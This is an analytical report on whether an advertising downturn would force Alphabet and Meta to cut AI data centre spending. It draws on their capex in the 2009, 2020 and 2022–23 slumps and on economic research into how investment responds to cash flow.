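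In October, the research firm WARC forecast that global advertising spending would grow 11.9% in 2026, and it raised its 2027 forecast too, according to MediaPost's *Global Ad Composite Rises On WARC Upgrade* (2026). AdverTimes' *世界の広告費、2027年にデジタルが初の7割超え リテールメディアが成長けん引* (2026) reports that in December the Japanese advertising group Dentsu forecast growth of 6.5% in 2026, to $1.09 trillion, and 6.3% in 2027, to $1.16 trillion. Dentsu seems to count less of the market than WPP Media does, since its total is smaller. In May, Dentsu had forecast 5.0% for 2026, and it attributes most of the increase to the football World Cup, the Winter Olympics and elections.

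Alphabet, Meta and Amazon took in $164.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate they would take in about $660 billion a year, or half of WPP Media's total for worldwide advertising. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, which uses WARC's figures, puts their combined share at 58.8%. WARC's percentages probably exclude China, where Google and Meta have few users.

Taking customers from other media used to protect these companies in a recession, but they are now so large that it protects them less. Dentsu expects digital advertising to exceed 70% of all advertising spending in 2027. At a 70% share, if total advertising fell 10%, digital revenue would stay flat only if other media combined lost a third of their revenue.

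### Whether a 15% shortfall would be severe

In the advertising shock, revenue comes in 15% below plan for one year. At third-quarter rates, Alphabet would lose $12.3 billion a quarter and Meta $9.5 billion, about 29% of each company's operating cash flow. Lower payments to partner sites and phone makers would reduce Alphabet's loss to about 23% of operating cash flow, and both companies would pay less tax.

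This would be a severe shock by historical standards. If the elasticity of advertising to GDP is 1.4 to 2.4, GDP would have to fall 6–11% below trend to cause it. It would also exceed the estimated 12% shortfall in online advertising in 2009, although US online advertising revenue fell by about a quarter in the two years after 2000.

A shortfall against plan is different from a fall from the previous year, because the plan already includes growth. If a company plans to grow 10% and misses that plan by 15%, its revenue is 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of the previous year's, a fall of 6.5%. The table applies the same calculation to current growth rates.

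| Planned growth | Source of the growth rate | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | Dentsu's market forecast for 2027 | −9.6% |
| 8.5% | WPP Media's market forecast for 2027 | −7.8% |
| 11% | Alphabet's advertising, third quarter of 2026 | −5.7% |
| 26% | Meta's advertising, third quarter of 2026 | +7.1% |

For the whole market, the shock would mean a fall of 8–10%, close to the global fall in 2009 and the US fall in 2001. Meta could suffer the same shock and still report growth. For capital spending, a shortfall against plan matters more than the change from the previous year, because companies order chips and sign building contracts based on the revenue they expect. Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes a full-year revenue forecast, so outsiders can only estimate those plans, with analysts' expectations as a rough substitute. Google's Search revenue was just under 3% below those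 expectations in the third quarter of 2026.

A fall in advertising could also coincide with a fall in AI investment. The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid 'radical uncertainty' in global ad market* (2026) links the current growth in advertising to the AI boom, and Dentsu expects technology companies to increase their advertising by 11.8% in 2027, partly because of competition in AI. If investors stopped funding AI companies, some of that advertising would disappear, as internet start-ups' advertising did when they failed after 2000. Google and Meta would then lose advertising revenue just as investors became less willing to finance their data centres.

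## What Google and Meta did with data centre spending in past advertising downturns

Advertising weakened sharply three times between 2008 and 2023, and each time Google or Meta spent less on capital expenditure (capex) than it had planned. Google cut its capex by two thirds in 2009, although its advertising revenue grew by 8% that year. In 2020 Alphabet and Facebook (Meta's name until 2021) dropped planned increases and spent roughly as much as in 2019. Meta cut its capex by 12% in 2023, a year after its annual revenue fell for the first time. Neither company was short of cash, and their managers mostly gave reasons other than lost revenue, so it is not obvious how much the advertising downturns contributed.

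### Google's two-thirds cut in 2009

Google earned 97% of its revenue from advertising in 2008, which made it more like today's Meta than today's Alphabet. According to Google's *Form 10-K* for 2010, advertising revenue rose from $21.1 billion in 2008 to $22.9 billion in 2009, while capex fell from $2.36 billion to $0.81 billion.

| Quarter | Google's revenue, change on a year earlier | Capex ($ millions) |
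|---|---|---|
| Q1 2008 | +42% | 842 |
| Q2 2008 | +39% | 698 |
| Q3 2008 | +31% | 452 |
| Q4 2008 | +18% | 368 |
| Q1 2009 | +6% | 263 |
| Q2 2009 | +3% | 139 |
| Q3 2009 | +7% | 186 |
| Q4 2009 | +17% | 221 |

Google's revenue never fell year on year, but by the second quarter of 2009 it had almost stopped growing. AP's *Google's slowing ad sales trump record 2Q profit* (2009) reported that a stronger dollar had reduced Google's revenue by about $375 million that quarter, and that growth would otherwise have been about 10%. The rest of the slowdown came largely from the recession. Clicks on ads rose about 15% in 2009, but the average price per click fell about 7%. Google thought this was partly because advertisers had lowered their bids as each click led to fewer sales.

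Google's 2009 revenue probably fell well short of its own expectations. If Google had planned on 20–30% growth, its revenue came in 10–17% below plan, close to the advertising shock of 15%. But Google didn't publish its plan, and its growth was already slowing before the crisis.

Even so, Google had plenty of money. Operating cash flow rose 19% in 2009, to $9.3 billion, and Google spent only 9% of it on capex, down from 30% the year before. Its cash and marketable securities grew from $15.8 billion to $24.5 billion, about forty times the cost of the $600 million data centre it had put on hold in Oklahoma.

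### Thrift or surplus capacity

In October 2008 Google's new chief financial officer, Patrick Pichette, attributed the fall in capex to economies of scale, more efficient systems and Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing (*Q3 2008 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2008). Google's managers did not describe the fall as a response to weak advertising, and they told investors they had "no plans of slowing down", according to *Google Capex Eases to $452M in 3Q* (Miller, 2008), a report on the trade news site Data Center Knowledge.

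When an analyst asked in April 2009 whether Google was deferring projects, Pichette said capex was "lumpy", meaning that it comes in bursts as large projects start and finish. He gave the example of a newly bought site in Scandinavia where winter weather would delay the work (123jump's *Google Q1 Earnings Call Transcript* (2009)). In January 2010 he explained more fully that Google had used its existing capacity better and that some new chips had performed unusually well (*Q4 2009 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2010)).

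Google's delay of its data centre in Pryor, Oklahoma, suggests that caution also played a part. Google had planned to open the site in early 2009 but announced the delay in October 2008, the same month it denied slowing down. Data Center Knowledge reported that an administrator of the industrial park had told the local newspaper the slowing economy was a factor, while Google said it was staggering new capacity after opening several other sites. Microsoft delayed a similar project in Iowa. Data Center Knowledge judged in *Will Project Delays Kill Data Center Incentives?* (2009) that neither company was likely to run out of capacity soon.

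Google was saving money elsewhere too. It cut general and administrative costs by 23% in the second quarter of 2009, made its first significant job cuts and, in Pichette's words, focused on "capital preservation" when it invested its cash. 123jump also reports that Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, told analysts that Google would stay very conservative with its cash. This is good evidence that managers had become more cautious, but it doesn't show how much of the capex cut was due to that caution.

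Google's capex fell by $390 million, or 46%, between the first and third quarters of 2008, while revenue was still growing by more than 30%. Lehman Brothers, the bank whose failure turned a downturn into a global financial crisis, collapsed only two weeks before the end of that period. Capex then fell by another $313 million by the second quarter of 2009. This timing suggests that about 55% of the total decline came too early for the crisis to explain it, unless Google's managers expected a recession that was not yet visible in their sales figures.

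*Google Slashes CapEx Even Further* (Miller, 2009) attributed the low spending to both existing capacity and the financial crisis. Google already had ample capacity from four new US data centres it had announced in 2007, and after the crisis it cut back further by delaying its $600 million Pryor project. That delay can explain at most 39% of the $1.55 billion fall in capex between 2008 and 2009, and only if Google had spent none of the $600 million before it stopped. Google also slowed other sites, so the crisis may have caused somewhat more of the fall than the Pryor delay explains.

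The downturn itself doesn't seem to have created a surplus at Google, as a recession can when growth stops and buildings planned for it stand empty. Paid clicks, a rough measure of how much work its computers had to do, rose 18% in the third quarter of 2008 and 15% in the second quarter of 2009. Advertisers paid less per click, but use of Google kept growing almost as fast. In 2009 the company spent $810 million on new equipment and buildings, less than the $1.24 billion by which its existing ones depreciated. It could not have met growing demand this way for long without spare capacity or much better machines.

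The recovery also fits the surplus explanation better. If Google had put off much urgent work, its spending should have jumped well above the old level once the crisis passed. Capex did reach $4.0 billion in 2010, but Google spent $1.8 billion of that on an office building in New York. The remaining $2.2 billion was slightly less than its 2008 capex, although its revenue was 35% higher. Google restarted construction at Pryor in October 2010 and planned to open the site by the end of 2011, almost three years late. It said then that it had stopped because it already had enough servers, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Resumes Work on Oklahoma Data Center* (2010).

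The crisis probably explains less than half of the cut. It seems to have prolonged a pause that Google had already begun. In July 2009, the analyst Colin Gillis worried that the savings had caused recent outages in Google's email and other services. Pichette denied skimping, and only the timing supports Gillis's suspicion.

### Alphabet and Facebook in 2020

The pandemic hit advertising faster than the financial crisis had. Google's search advertising was growing well in January and February 2020, but by the end of March it was about 15% lower than a year earlier. Alphabet's total advertising revenue fell 8% in the second quarter.

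Alphabet changed its spending plans within weeks. In mid-April Pichai told staff that the company would be "recalibrating the focus and pace" of its investment in data centres and machines, according to Data Center Frontier's *Google Will ‘Recalibrate’ Spending on Data Centers, Citing COVID-19* (2020). Two weeks later, on its *2020 Q1 Earnings Call* (2020), Alphabet said it expected total capex to fall modestly from 2019's $23.5 billion. In February it had expected to spend more than in 2019 on both offices and technical infrastructure, its term for data centres, servers and networks.

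Most of the change was in spending on offices. Stay-at-home orders had stopped building work, and Alphabet had also decided to buy office buildings more slowly. It expected spending on technical infrastructure to stay at about the 2019 level, with more going to servers and less to construction. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, attributed the lower infrastructure forecast to delayed building work and more efficient use of servers.

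Alphabet could afford everything it planned. It held about $117 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, equal to five years of capex at the 2019 rate, and in that quarter it spent $8.5 billion on share buybacks and $6.0 billion on capex. Porat said that efficiency savings would free resources for areas such as machine learning and cloud, so the downturn still seems to have changed the company's priorities.

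Facebook made a larger change in April, lowering its 2020 capex guidance from $17–19 billion to $14–16 billion. It attributed the cut to construction that had stopped under the same orders. It held about $60 billion in cash and securities. By July, construction had resumed and Facebook expected to spend about $16 billion, the top of the lower range.

Advertising recovered in the second half of 2020 as shopping moved online. Over the full year, Alphabet's advertising revenue grew 9% and Facebook's grew 21%. Alphabet spent $22.3 billion on capex, 5% less than in 2019. Facebook spent $15.7 billion, almost exactly the same as in 2019 and about 13% below the middle of its original guidance.

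Both companies were slow to make up for the missing investment. In 2021 Alphabet's advertising revenue rose 43% and its capex rose 11%, to $24.6 billion. Facebook's advertising revenue rose 37% and its capex rose 22%, to $19.2 billion. Between 2019 and 2021 capex fell from 15% of revenue to 10% at Alphabet and from 22% to 16% at Facebook. Managers may have stayed cautious, or construction may not have kept up with an unexpected advertising boom.

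The episode is weak evidence about how these companies respond to lost advertising, because the pandemic cut revenue and closed building sites at the same time. Facebook's forecast rose again when construction restarted, which suggests that the closures mattered more than the lost revenue. The advertising slump also ended within a few months, and both companies might have cut spending far more if it had lasted a year.

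### Meta's first fall in revenue

Meta's revenue fell year on year for the first time in the second quarter of 2022 and again in the next two quarters, for several overlapping reasons. Its advertising revenue for the whole year was $113.6 billion, down 1% after growing 37% in 2021 (Meta, 2023).

In 2021, Apple had begun requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, which made it harder for Meta to target ads and prove that they led to sales. Meta estimated the cost at about $10 billion for 2022. It was also competing with TikTok for attention and had responded by promoting its own short videos, Reels, which earned less from advertising than its older formats.

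The economy was also weakening. By the third quarter of 2022, Meta's chief financial officer, David Wehner, was blaming weak demand from advertisers more than Apple's change, according to AdExchanger's *Citing Ad Revenue Woes, Meta Will Be ‘Same Size Or Slightly Smaller’* (2022). Apple's change was affecting annual growth less because it had already been in force a year earlier. Meta showed 17% more ads than in the third quarter of 2021, but the average price fell 18%.

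Meta's 2022 revenue was $116.6 billion. Adding back the $6.0 billion that Meta said it lost to exchange rates and the $10 billion attributed to Apple gives growth of about 12%. The other 25 percentage points of slowdown since 2021 must come from the economy, TikTok and Reels, and the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping. This rough estimate treats Meta's $10 billion figure as exact, and part of Apple's effect had already reduced revenue in 2021, so Apple's true share of the slowdown is probably smaller.

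Meta's capex, by contrast, rose 67% in 2022, from $19.2 billion to $32.0 billion, because the company was paying for expansion it had already decided on. Operating cash flow fell 12% to $50.5 billion, and free cash flow halved to about $18 billion. Meta nevertheless bought back $27.9 billion of its shares that year and borrowed $9.9 billion, its first long-term debt. It ended 2022 with $40.7 billion in cash and securities.

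### Why Meta cut its 2023 budget

In October 2022 Meta expected to spend $34–39 billion on capex in 2023. David Wehner, then its chief financial officer, said that AI capacity accounted for substantially all of the planned increase. Investors reacted badly, and Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day. The company soon narrowed the range to $34–37 billion, then lowered it to $30–33 billion in February 2023. It said it would spend less on construction that year because it was moving to a cheaper data centre design that could handle both AI and other work. It had also cancelled several data centre projects and written off $1.3 billion of assets.

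Meta (2024) reported 2023 capex of $28.1 billion, 12% less than in 2022 and 21% below the middle of its earlier forecast of $34–37 billion. Meta had lowered its forecast again in July 2023, citing savings on servers for non-AI work and delays that pushed some spending into 2024.

Lack of money explains little of the repeated cuts to Meta's 2023 capex forecast. Advertising revenue recovered quickly, growing 16% that year, and operating cash flow rose 41% to $71.1 billion. Meta spent $20.0 billion on share buybacks in 2023, nearly three times the $7.4 billion gap between its actual capex and the midpoint of its earlier $34–37 billion forecast. Reality Labs also lost more in 2023 than the $13.7 billion it had lost in 2022. If Meta had needed cash for data centres, it could have cut these larger, less urgent expenses.

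The design change is a credible reason, because a company that wants to house dense racks of AI chips gains little by finishing buildings that can't hold them. Meta took a $1.3 billion write-off to abandon projects it had started, so the new design was unlikely to be only an excuse. But the timing also fits shareholder pressure to save money, which would have given Meta more reason to look for a cheaper design.

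Meta came under intense investor pressure in 2022, when its shares lost about 64% of their value. In an open letter that October, the investment firm Altimeter Capital asked Meta to cut its annual capex by at least $5 billion, to $25 billion. Enders Analysis' *A test for tech* (2022) observed that investors were hostile to companies that tried to spend through a downturn, while competition from TikTok and progress in AI pushed those companies to invest.

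Shareholders could not outvote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. He owned only about 13% of the company but held about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. The low share price still hurt Meta because it paid employees partly in shares, worth $12.0 billion in 2022. After a 64% fall in the price, it had to grant almost three times as many shares to give an engineer the same pay. Zuckerberg declared 2023 the "Year of Efficiency", and Meta's shares rose by more than 20% the day after it announced the lower capex range. Meta also added $40 billion to its buyback programme at the same time, so the rise can't be attributed to the capex cut alone.

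Meta protected its AI spending while it cut other costs. In 2023 it reduced its staff by 22%, cancelled buildings and spent less on non-AI servers. Its capex began to grow again in the last months of that year and reached $39.2 billion in 2024, 40% more than in 2023. In February 2024 Meta had forecast $30–37 billion for the year and said that its AI research and products would keep spending growing.

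### Alphabet in the same downturn

The 2022 downturn hurt Alphabet less than Meta. Alphabet's advertising revenue grew 7% over the year and fell by about 4% in the fourth quarter. Search ads rely mostly on what a person has just typed, so Apple's tracking change did less damage to Google than to Meta. Alphabet held about $114 billion in cash and securities, nearly three times as much as Meta.

Alphabet raised its capex by 28% in 2022, to $31.5 billion, and by another 2% in 2023, to $32.3 billion. For 2023 it planned to spend more on technical infrastructure and less on offices, the same shift it had made in 2020. It also announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. Like Meta, it first cut spending on staff and buildings unrelated to AI, but it did not need to cancel data centres because its spending had not surged as Meta's had. Alphabet's capex then rose 63% in 2024.

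### How the changes in revenue and capex compare

Dollar figures in the table are in billions. Capex includes principal payments on finance leases for Facebook and Meta but not for Google and Alphabet.

| Company and year | Change in advertising revenue | Change in capex | Capex as a share of operating cash flow | Cash and securities at year end | Change in capex the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
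| Google, 2009 | +8% | −66% | 9% | 24.5 | +174%, excluding the New York office |
| Alphabet, 2020 | +9% | −5% | 34% | 136.7 | +11% |
| Facebook, 2020 | +21% | 0% | 41% | 62.0 | +22% |
| Meta, 2022 | −1% | +67% | 63% | 40.7 | −12% |
| Meta, 2023 | +16% | −12% | 40% | 65.4 | +40% |
| Alphabet, 2022 | +7% | +28% | 34% | 113.8 | +2% |
| Alphabet, 2023 | +6% | +2% | 32% | 110.9 | +63% |

Annual changes in revenue and capex have no clear relationship in this table. Advertising revenue fell only in the year that capex rose most, and the largest cut in capex came in a year when revenue grew. One reason is that each year's capex pays for projects that managers approved a year or more earlier. Comparing capex with plans would be more useful, but only Facebook and Meta published a full range for the year.

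The cuts came quickly and were short. Google's capex fell 69% in the three quarters after Q3 2008, Alphabet revised its forecast about six weeks after advertising slumped, and Meta set a new budget three quarters after its revenue first fell. Google's capex began to rise again in Q3 2009, and Meta's low point lasted less than a year. In 2009, the percentage cut in Google's capex was several times larger than any plausible shortfall in its revenue, but Google had surplus capacity, so this is a poor guide to what a company with full data centres would do.

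These companies could have afforded not to cut, so their behaviour is better evidence of what managers prefer than of what a shortage of cash forces them to do. Economists have studied the effects of cash shortages using data on thousands of firms. This comparison covers only seven company-years, and the same few managers made most of the decisions.

Capex never exceeded 63% of annual operating cash flow in the table, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was 106% at Meta and 122% at Alphabet. A similar fall in advertising revenue would therefore put much more pressure on their budgets. However, both companies now treat AI as the investment to protect, as Meta did even in 2023, when its shareholders wanted savings.

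Past cuts were also easier to make. At the end of 2010 Google had $2.4 billion of open purchase orders that it could cancel before delivery. The purchases it could not cancel came to only $565 million, about 14% of that year's capex. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its capex guidance for 2026, though not all of them are for capex. The company has far less freedom to stop paying at short notice than it did in 2010.

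In 2008 Google could delay a quarter of a year's capex by stopping work on one $600 million site. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026), a directory entry from a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that an AI data centre Google now runs in the same town as that site cost $13.9 billion. That is 23 times as much as the 2008 project, but only about 7% of Alphabet's capex guidance for 2026. To cut capex by a quarter today, Alphabet would have to stop three or four projects of that size before it had paid for the chips.

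## Whether a fall in cash flow itself cuts investment

A recession can reduce a company's cash flow and its investment at the same time without one causing the other. When shoppers stop spending, a retailer earns less and also has less reason to open new shops, so it would build fewer even if it had plenty of cash. If Meta's advertising revenue and data centre budget both fell, the cause could be a lack of money or a gloomier view of what AI will earn. If the cause is a lack of money, an advertising slump would slow AI development even if AI's prospects stayed as good as before. Otherwise, the slump would matter only as far as it changed managers' view of those prospects.

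Investment–cash flow sensitivity is how much a firm's investment changes when its cash flow changes while its investment opportunities stay the same. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how large it is and what it means.

### The standard regression

Most studies estimate an equation of this form across many firms and years:

**investment / capital = a + b × Q + c × (cash flow / capital)**

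Capital is the value of the firm's buildings and equipment, and dividing by it makes large and small firms comparable. Q, which stands in for investment opportunities, is the firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If investors value a company at $150 billion and its assets would cost $100 billion to replace, Q is 1.5. Investors then expect a dollar of assets to be worth more than a dollar when this company owns them, so it should expand.

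In the simplest theory, Q sums up everything that matters for investment, so c is zero. A positive c means that firms with more cash flow invest more than other firms with the same Q. If c is 0.3, a $10 billion fall in cash flow goes with $3 billion less investment.

Lewellen and Lewellen (2013), in *Investment and cashflow*, set out a model in which c has a clear meaning. Changing the pace of investment is costly, and so is raising money from outside, and both costs grow with the square of the amount. For a firm that maximises its value, their equations give

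**c = f / (f + g)**

where f is how steeply the cost of outside money rises and g is how steeply the cost of changing the pace of investment rises. If outside money costs no more than the firm's own, f is zero and so is c. If f and g are equal, c is one half. The formula applies only when the firm wants to invest more than it earns, because otherwise it needs no outside money.

Researchers can't observe the Q that matters, which is the value of the next project, so they use the ratio of the whole firm's market value to its book value. If that ratio is a poor guide to the firm's prospects, cash flow may contain the missing information. A positive c would then show only that profitable firms have good projects.

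### The dispute over what c means

Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, interpret the sensitivity of investment to cash flow as a sign that outside money is expensive. Managers know more than investors about their firms' projects, so investors who can't tell good firms from bad ones pay too little for good firms' new shares. Lenders face the same problem and also charge more as debt grows. A firm therefore uses its own cash first.

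Fazzari and colleagues tested this on 422 US manufacturers between 1970 and 1984, sorted by dividends. If outside money were cheap, dividend policy should be unrelated to investment, because any firm could borrow when its cash flow fell. But in the 49 firms that paid out less than 10% of their income in at least ten of the fifteen years, investment followed cash flow closely. After removing trends, the correlation between the two was 0.92, compared with 0.20 among the 334 firms with the highest dividends. Regressions that control for Q also gave the low-dividend firms a larger cash flow coefficient, c. Fazzari and colleagues thought a theory in which cash flow plays no role might still suit mature companies with well-known prospects.

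Kaplan and Zingales (1997), in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, re-examined the same 49 firms by reading what managers had told shareholders each year about their finances. In 85% of cases, the firm could have invested more if it had chosen to. Hewlett-Packard, one of the 49, reported in 1982 that paying for its own growth had never held it back. Among the healthier firms, whose profits comfortably covered their interest payments every year, c was twice as large as among the rest.

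Investment can be more sensitive to cash flow at a richer firm than at one that is very short of cash. The firm short of cash will still pay a high price for outside money to fund its very best projects, so losing one more dollar of its own changes its investment little. The richer firm may be choosing among many projects with similar, modest returns, and a small rise in its cost of money can rule out a lot of them. Kaplan and Zingales added that overly cautious managers may invest only what the firm earns, even when outside money is cheap.

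Fazzari and colleagues contested these findings, and Kaplan and Zingales replied in *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints*. Both groups found that investment at these firms moved with cash flow, but they disagreed mostly about why. A cautious manager who budgets by this year's earnings would cut AI spending in an advertising slump much as a manager who could not borrow would.

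### The oil companies of 1986

A cleaner test needs a company that loses cash in one business while the prospects of another stay the same. Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) uses the oil price collapse of 1986 as such a case, the closest parallel in this literature to an advertising company that pays for AI.

Lamont studied 26 large companies that produced oil and also ran businesses in other industries, such as chemicals. When the oil price fell, their oil divisions earned far less. The lower price was a good reason to drill fewer wells, but it did not make a chemical plant a worse investment, and cheaper raw materials might have made it a better one. If the non-oil units still invested less, it was probably because the parent had less cash to give them.

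The non-oil units cut investment by significantly more than the median firm in their industries. The cuts came mostly in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. That year, companies with more oil cash invested more in their non-oil businesses, but that relationship disappeared in 1986. Lamont's explanation was that the companies had been "awash in cash" and had propped up weak businesses until the money ran short.

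*Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (Schnure 1997) replied that cash had not run short. Suppose a company earns $100 million in 1985 and invests the $80 million it wants to. If it earns $60 million in 1986 and still wants to invest $80 million, it can invest only $60 million. Its cash flow has fallen by $40 million but its investment by only $20 million. A company that newly runs short of cash should therefore show a larger fall in cash flow than in investment, and only 12 of the 26 companies did. Cash flow rose at six of the others, including Du Pont, where it increased by $818 million while total investment fell by $309 million. Seven cut investment by more than their cash flow fell, and one increased investment.

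Most of the companies also looked rich. Fourteen bought back their own shares in 1986 and 12 sold bonds to the public, for more than $8 billion in all. The group's cash and securities rose from $25.0 billion to $31.5 billion, enough to pay for more than a year of capital spending. Schnure thought only Fina and Zapata, which had defaulted on some of its debt, were truly short of money. Yet the cut in Fina's chemical business was no larger than the cut in the typical non-oil unit.

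Schnure's evidence is strong against the idea that these companies could not pay for investment. It is weaker against Lamont's main finding, since a parent company can tighten every division's budget after a bad year, long before its cash runs out. Cash also fell at 13 of the 26 companies, and USX and Royal Dutch/Shell account for about 94% of the group's total rise. Lamont's result about subsidised units looks less secure than the main finding. By Schnure's count, only five of the 39 non-oil units invested more than their own pre-tax income in 1985, so few of them clearly needed a subsidy.

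Larger samples support the view that a company's divisions draw on a shared pool of cash. Shin and Stulz (1996), in *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies*, examined about 3,000 US companies between 1980 and 1992. In companies with five or more divisions, the smallest division's investment followed the other divisions' cash flow but was not reliably linked to its own. The largest division's investment followed its own cash flow. Companies did not steer extra money to small divisions in promising industries, which suggests that they divide the budget mostly by habit. But investment followed cash flow much less closely at companies with little debt or highly valued prospects.

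The opposite shock came in 1990, when Iraq's invasion of Kuwait doubled the oil price for a few months. Prices for oil delivery in early 1992 barely moved, so producers gained cash while their long-term prospects stayed the same. *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow* (Harford and Haushalter, 1998) found that 62% of 50 producers with a large windfall raised capital spending, compared with 39% of similar firms without one. These were small firms, though, with median cash of $2.3 million even after the windfall.

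### Whether the link has disappeared

The regression results changed as economists added newer data. *Why Did the Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivity Decline over Time?* (2016) puts c at about 0.4 in the 1960s and near zero by the 2000s. Chen and Chen (2012), in *Investment-cash flow sensitivity cannot be a good measure of financial constraints*, found that c had vanished even in the credit crunch of 2007–09, when many firms struggled to borrow. If firms still faced limits on borrowing then, c can't be measuring those limits. Chen and Chen tested whether changes in the mix of firms, cash reserves or research spending explained the decline, and none did.

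Part of the disappearance may come from poor data. Lewellen and Lewellen point out that most studies calculate cash flow as profit plus depreciation. Write-downs lower that figure without using any cash, and they have become much more common. Using a better measure, and counting the previous year's cash flow as well as the current year's, they found that from 1971 to 2009 firms with ample money invested $0.32 more for each extra dollar of cash flow, while the firms most likely to be short of money invested $0.63 more. Both estimates allow for errors in Q.

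They also separated cash flow that managers could have expected from surprises. Each dollar of expected cash flow was associated with $0.68 of extra investment in fixed assets, compared with $0.12 for a surprise dollar. Firms mostly used good surprises to repay debt, which suggests that they would mostly borrow after a bad surprise.

*Essays on Corporate Finance* (Yu, 2016) adds research, marketing, administration and acquisitions to its measure of investment, and adds the cash a firm held at the start of the year to its measure of internal funds. It also includes non-manufacturers in its sample. The estimated sensitivity of investment to internal funds was 570% higher than under the usual definitions, and it declined only modestly over time. Some of the difference is probably mechanical, because a firm that sells less also spends less on sales staff. But the broader measure captures cuts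 that capex misses, such as Meta's job cuts in 2023.

The most relevant study for hyperscalers is *Concentrating on q and cash flow* (Grullon, Hund and Weston, 2018), which found that the 100 biggest spenders account for 60% of all capital spending by US public companies. Cash flow was still the main driver of investment at large firms, even though they were not short of finance. Chen and Chen's result can therefore hold for the average firm but not for the firms that do most of the spending. Grullon and colleagues think cash flow matters at these large firms because it forecasts their investment opportunities better than Q does.

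### What this implies for hyperscalers

None of these studies covers the AI build-out, so applying their findings to it is an inference. A hyperscaler with large reserves and positive free cash flow resembles Schnure's oil companies and Kaplan and Zingales's healthy firms. It can pay for its planned investment after a bad year, so any cut is its managers' choice. Google's cut in 2009 fits this description.

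A company whose capex exceeds its operating cash flow, as Alphabet's, Amazon's and Meta's did in the third quarter of 2026, is closer to the low-dividend firms of the 1970s, which spent nearly all their cash flow on investment. It already depends on borrowing, new shares or reserves, so the formula for c applies to it and f matters. But negative free cash flow doesn't by itself make f large. Alphabet raised $41 billion from investors in that quarter, which suggests that it could still get outside money easily. In the first year, g is probably large because half-built data centres and firm chip orders are expensive to abandon, and a large g makes c smaller.

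Lewellen and Lewellen's estimates give a rough idea of how much investment would fall. In the advertising shock, Alphabet would lose about $39 billion of cash over the year, net of lower partner payments, and Meta about $38 billion, both before tax. The table multiplies those losses by each estimate and compares the result with the midpoint of each company's 2026 capex guidance.

| Estimate used | Investment lost per dollar of cash | Alphabet | Meta |
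|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise cash flow, all firms | $0.12 | $5 billion (2%) | $5 billion (3%) |
| Firms with ample money | $0.32 | $13 billion (6%) | $12 billion (9%) |
| Firms most likely to be short of money | $0.63 | $25 billion (12%) | $24 billion (17%) |

The estimates come from firms that spent far less, and they count acquisitions as investment. The lower two rows spread the effect over two years. At firms with ample money, nearly all of the effect came in the second year, so most of a cut caused by lost advertising might not appear until the following year's budget. In 2023, when it had plenty of cash, Meta undershot its capex forecast by 21%, which is more than even the largest figure here. Managers' judgement and shareholder pressure can evidently change capex more than a cash shortage typically does.

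Lamont's subsidised units are a useful comparison for an AI lab inside an advertising company. Meta's non-advertising revenue was $1.5 billion in the third quarter, and part of that came from headsets. AI sales can pay for at most a small fraction of its capex, so Meta's AI lab depends on cash from another business, as a chemical division did at an oil company. The comparison fits Google less well because its cloud business sells AI at a profit.

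The comparison between Meta's AI work and Lamont's non-oil units is weaker on how much managers want the spending. Scharfstein and Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* models a company where the heads of weak divisions bargain for bigger budgets, and the chief executive grants them as a kind of pay. A lean year gives the chief executive a good excuse to stop. At Meta, the push for AI comes from Zuckerberg, who controls the votes, and the company also uses AI to sell its ads. Reality Labs, its loss-making headset business, is probably closer to Lamont's non-oil units than the team that trains Muse is. The units also differ in size. The oil companies could find savings in small divisions, but AI equipment and buildings now make up most of Meta's capital spending, so any deep cut would have to include them.

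## What can replace lost cash: buybacks, reserves, debt, equity and leases

A company that loses advertising revenue can keep building data centres by buying back fewer of its own shares, using its cash reserves, borrowing, selling new shares or leasing capacity that someone else paid for. Meta and Alphabet have already stopped buying back shares, and both now need outside money even while advertising is strong. They could probably borrow enough to get through a one-year drop in advertising revenue, but that would be much harder if lenders and shareholders became less willing to fund them at the same time.

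### How the cushion shrank

Epoch AI used quarterly figures from the five hyperscalers' regulatory filings to fit constant growth rates to their combined operating cash flow and combined cash capex. The data run from the second quarter of 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year and cash capex by about 70%. At those rates, capex as a share of operating cash flow rises 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23), so a share of 72% would reach 100% in a year. The two trends cross around the third quarter of 2026.

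The crossing falls between the second and fourth quarters of 2026 if the cash flow trend starts anywhere from early 2022 to the second quarter of 2023. This range is narrow because the ratio is rising so fast that a 10% error in it shifts the date by only three or four months. Adjusting for seasonality, which matters because Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, delays the crossing by about a quarter. Epoch AI extended past growth and did not try to forecast how much the new data centres will earn, which is the larger uncertainty.

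Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had free cash flow of about −$26 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so their combined capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow when Epoch AI had projected it would. Epoch AI's projected dates for individual companies were less accurate.

| Company | Epoch AI's crossing date | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | −5.4 (latest accounts) |
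| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +18.6 |

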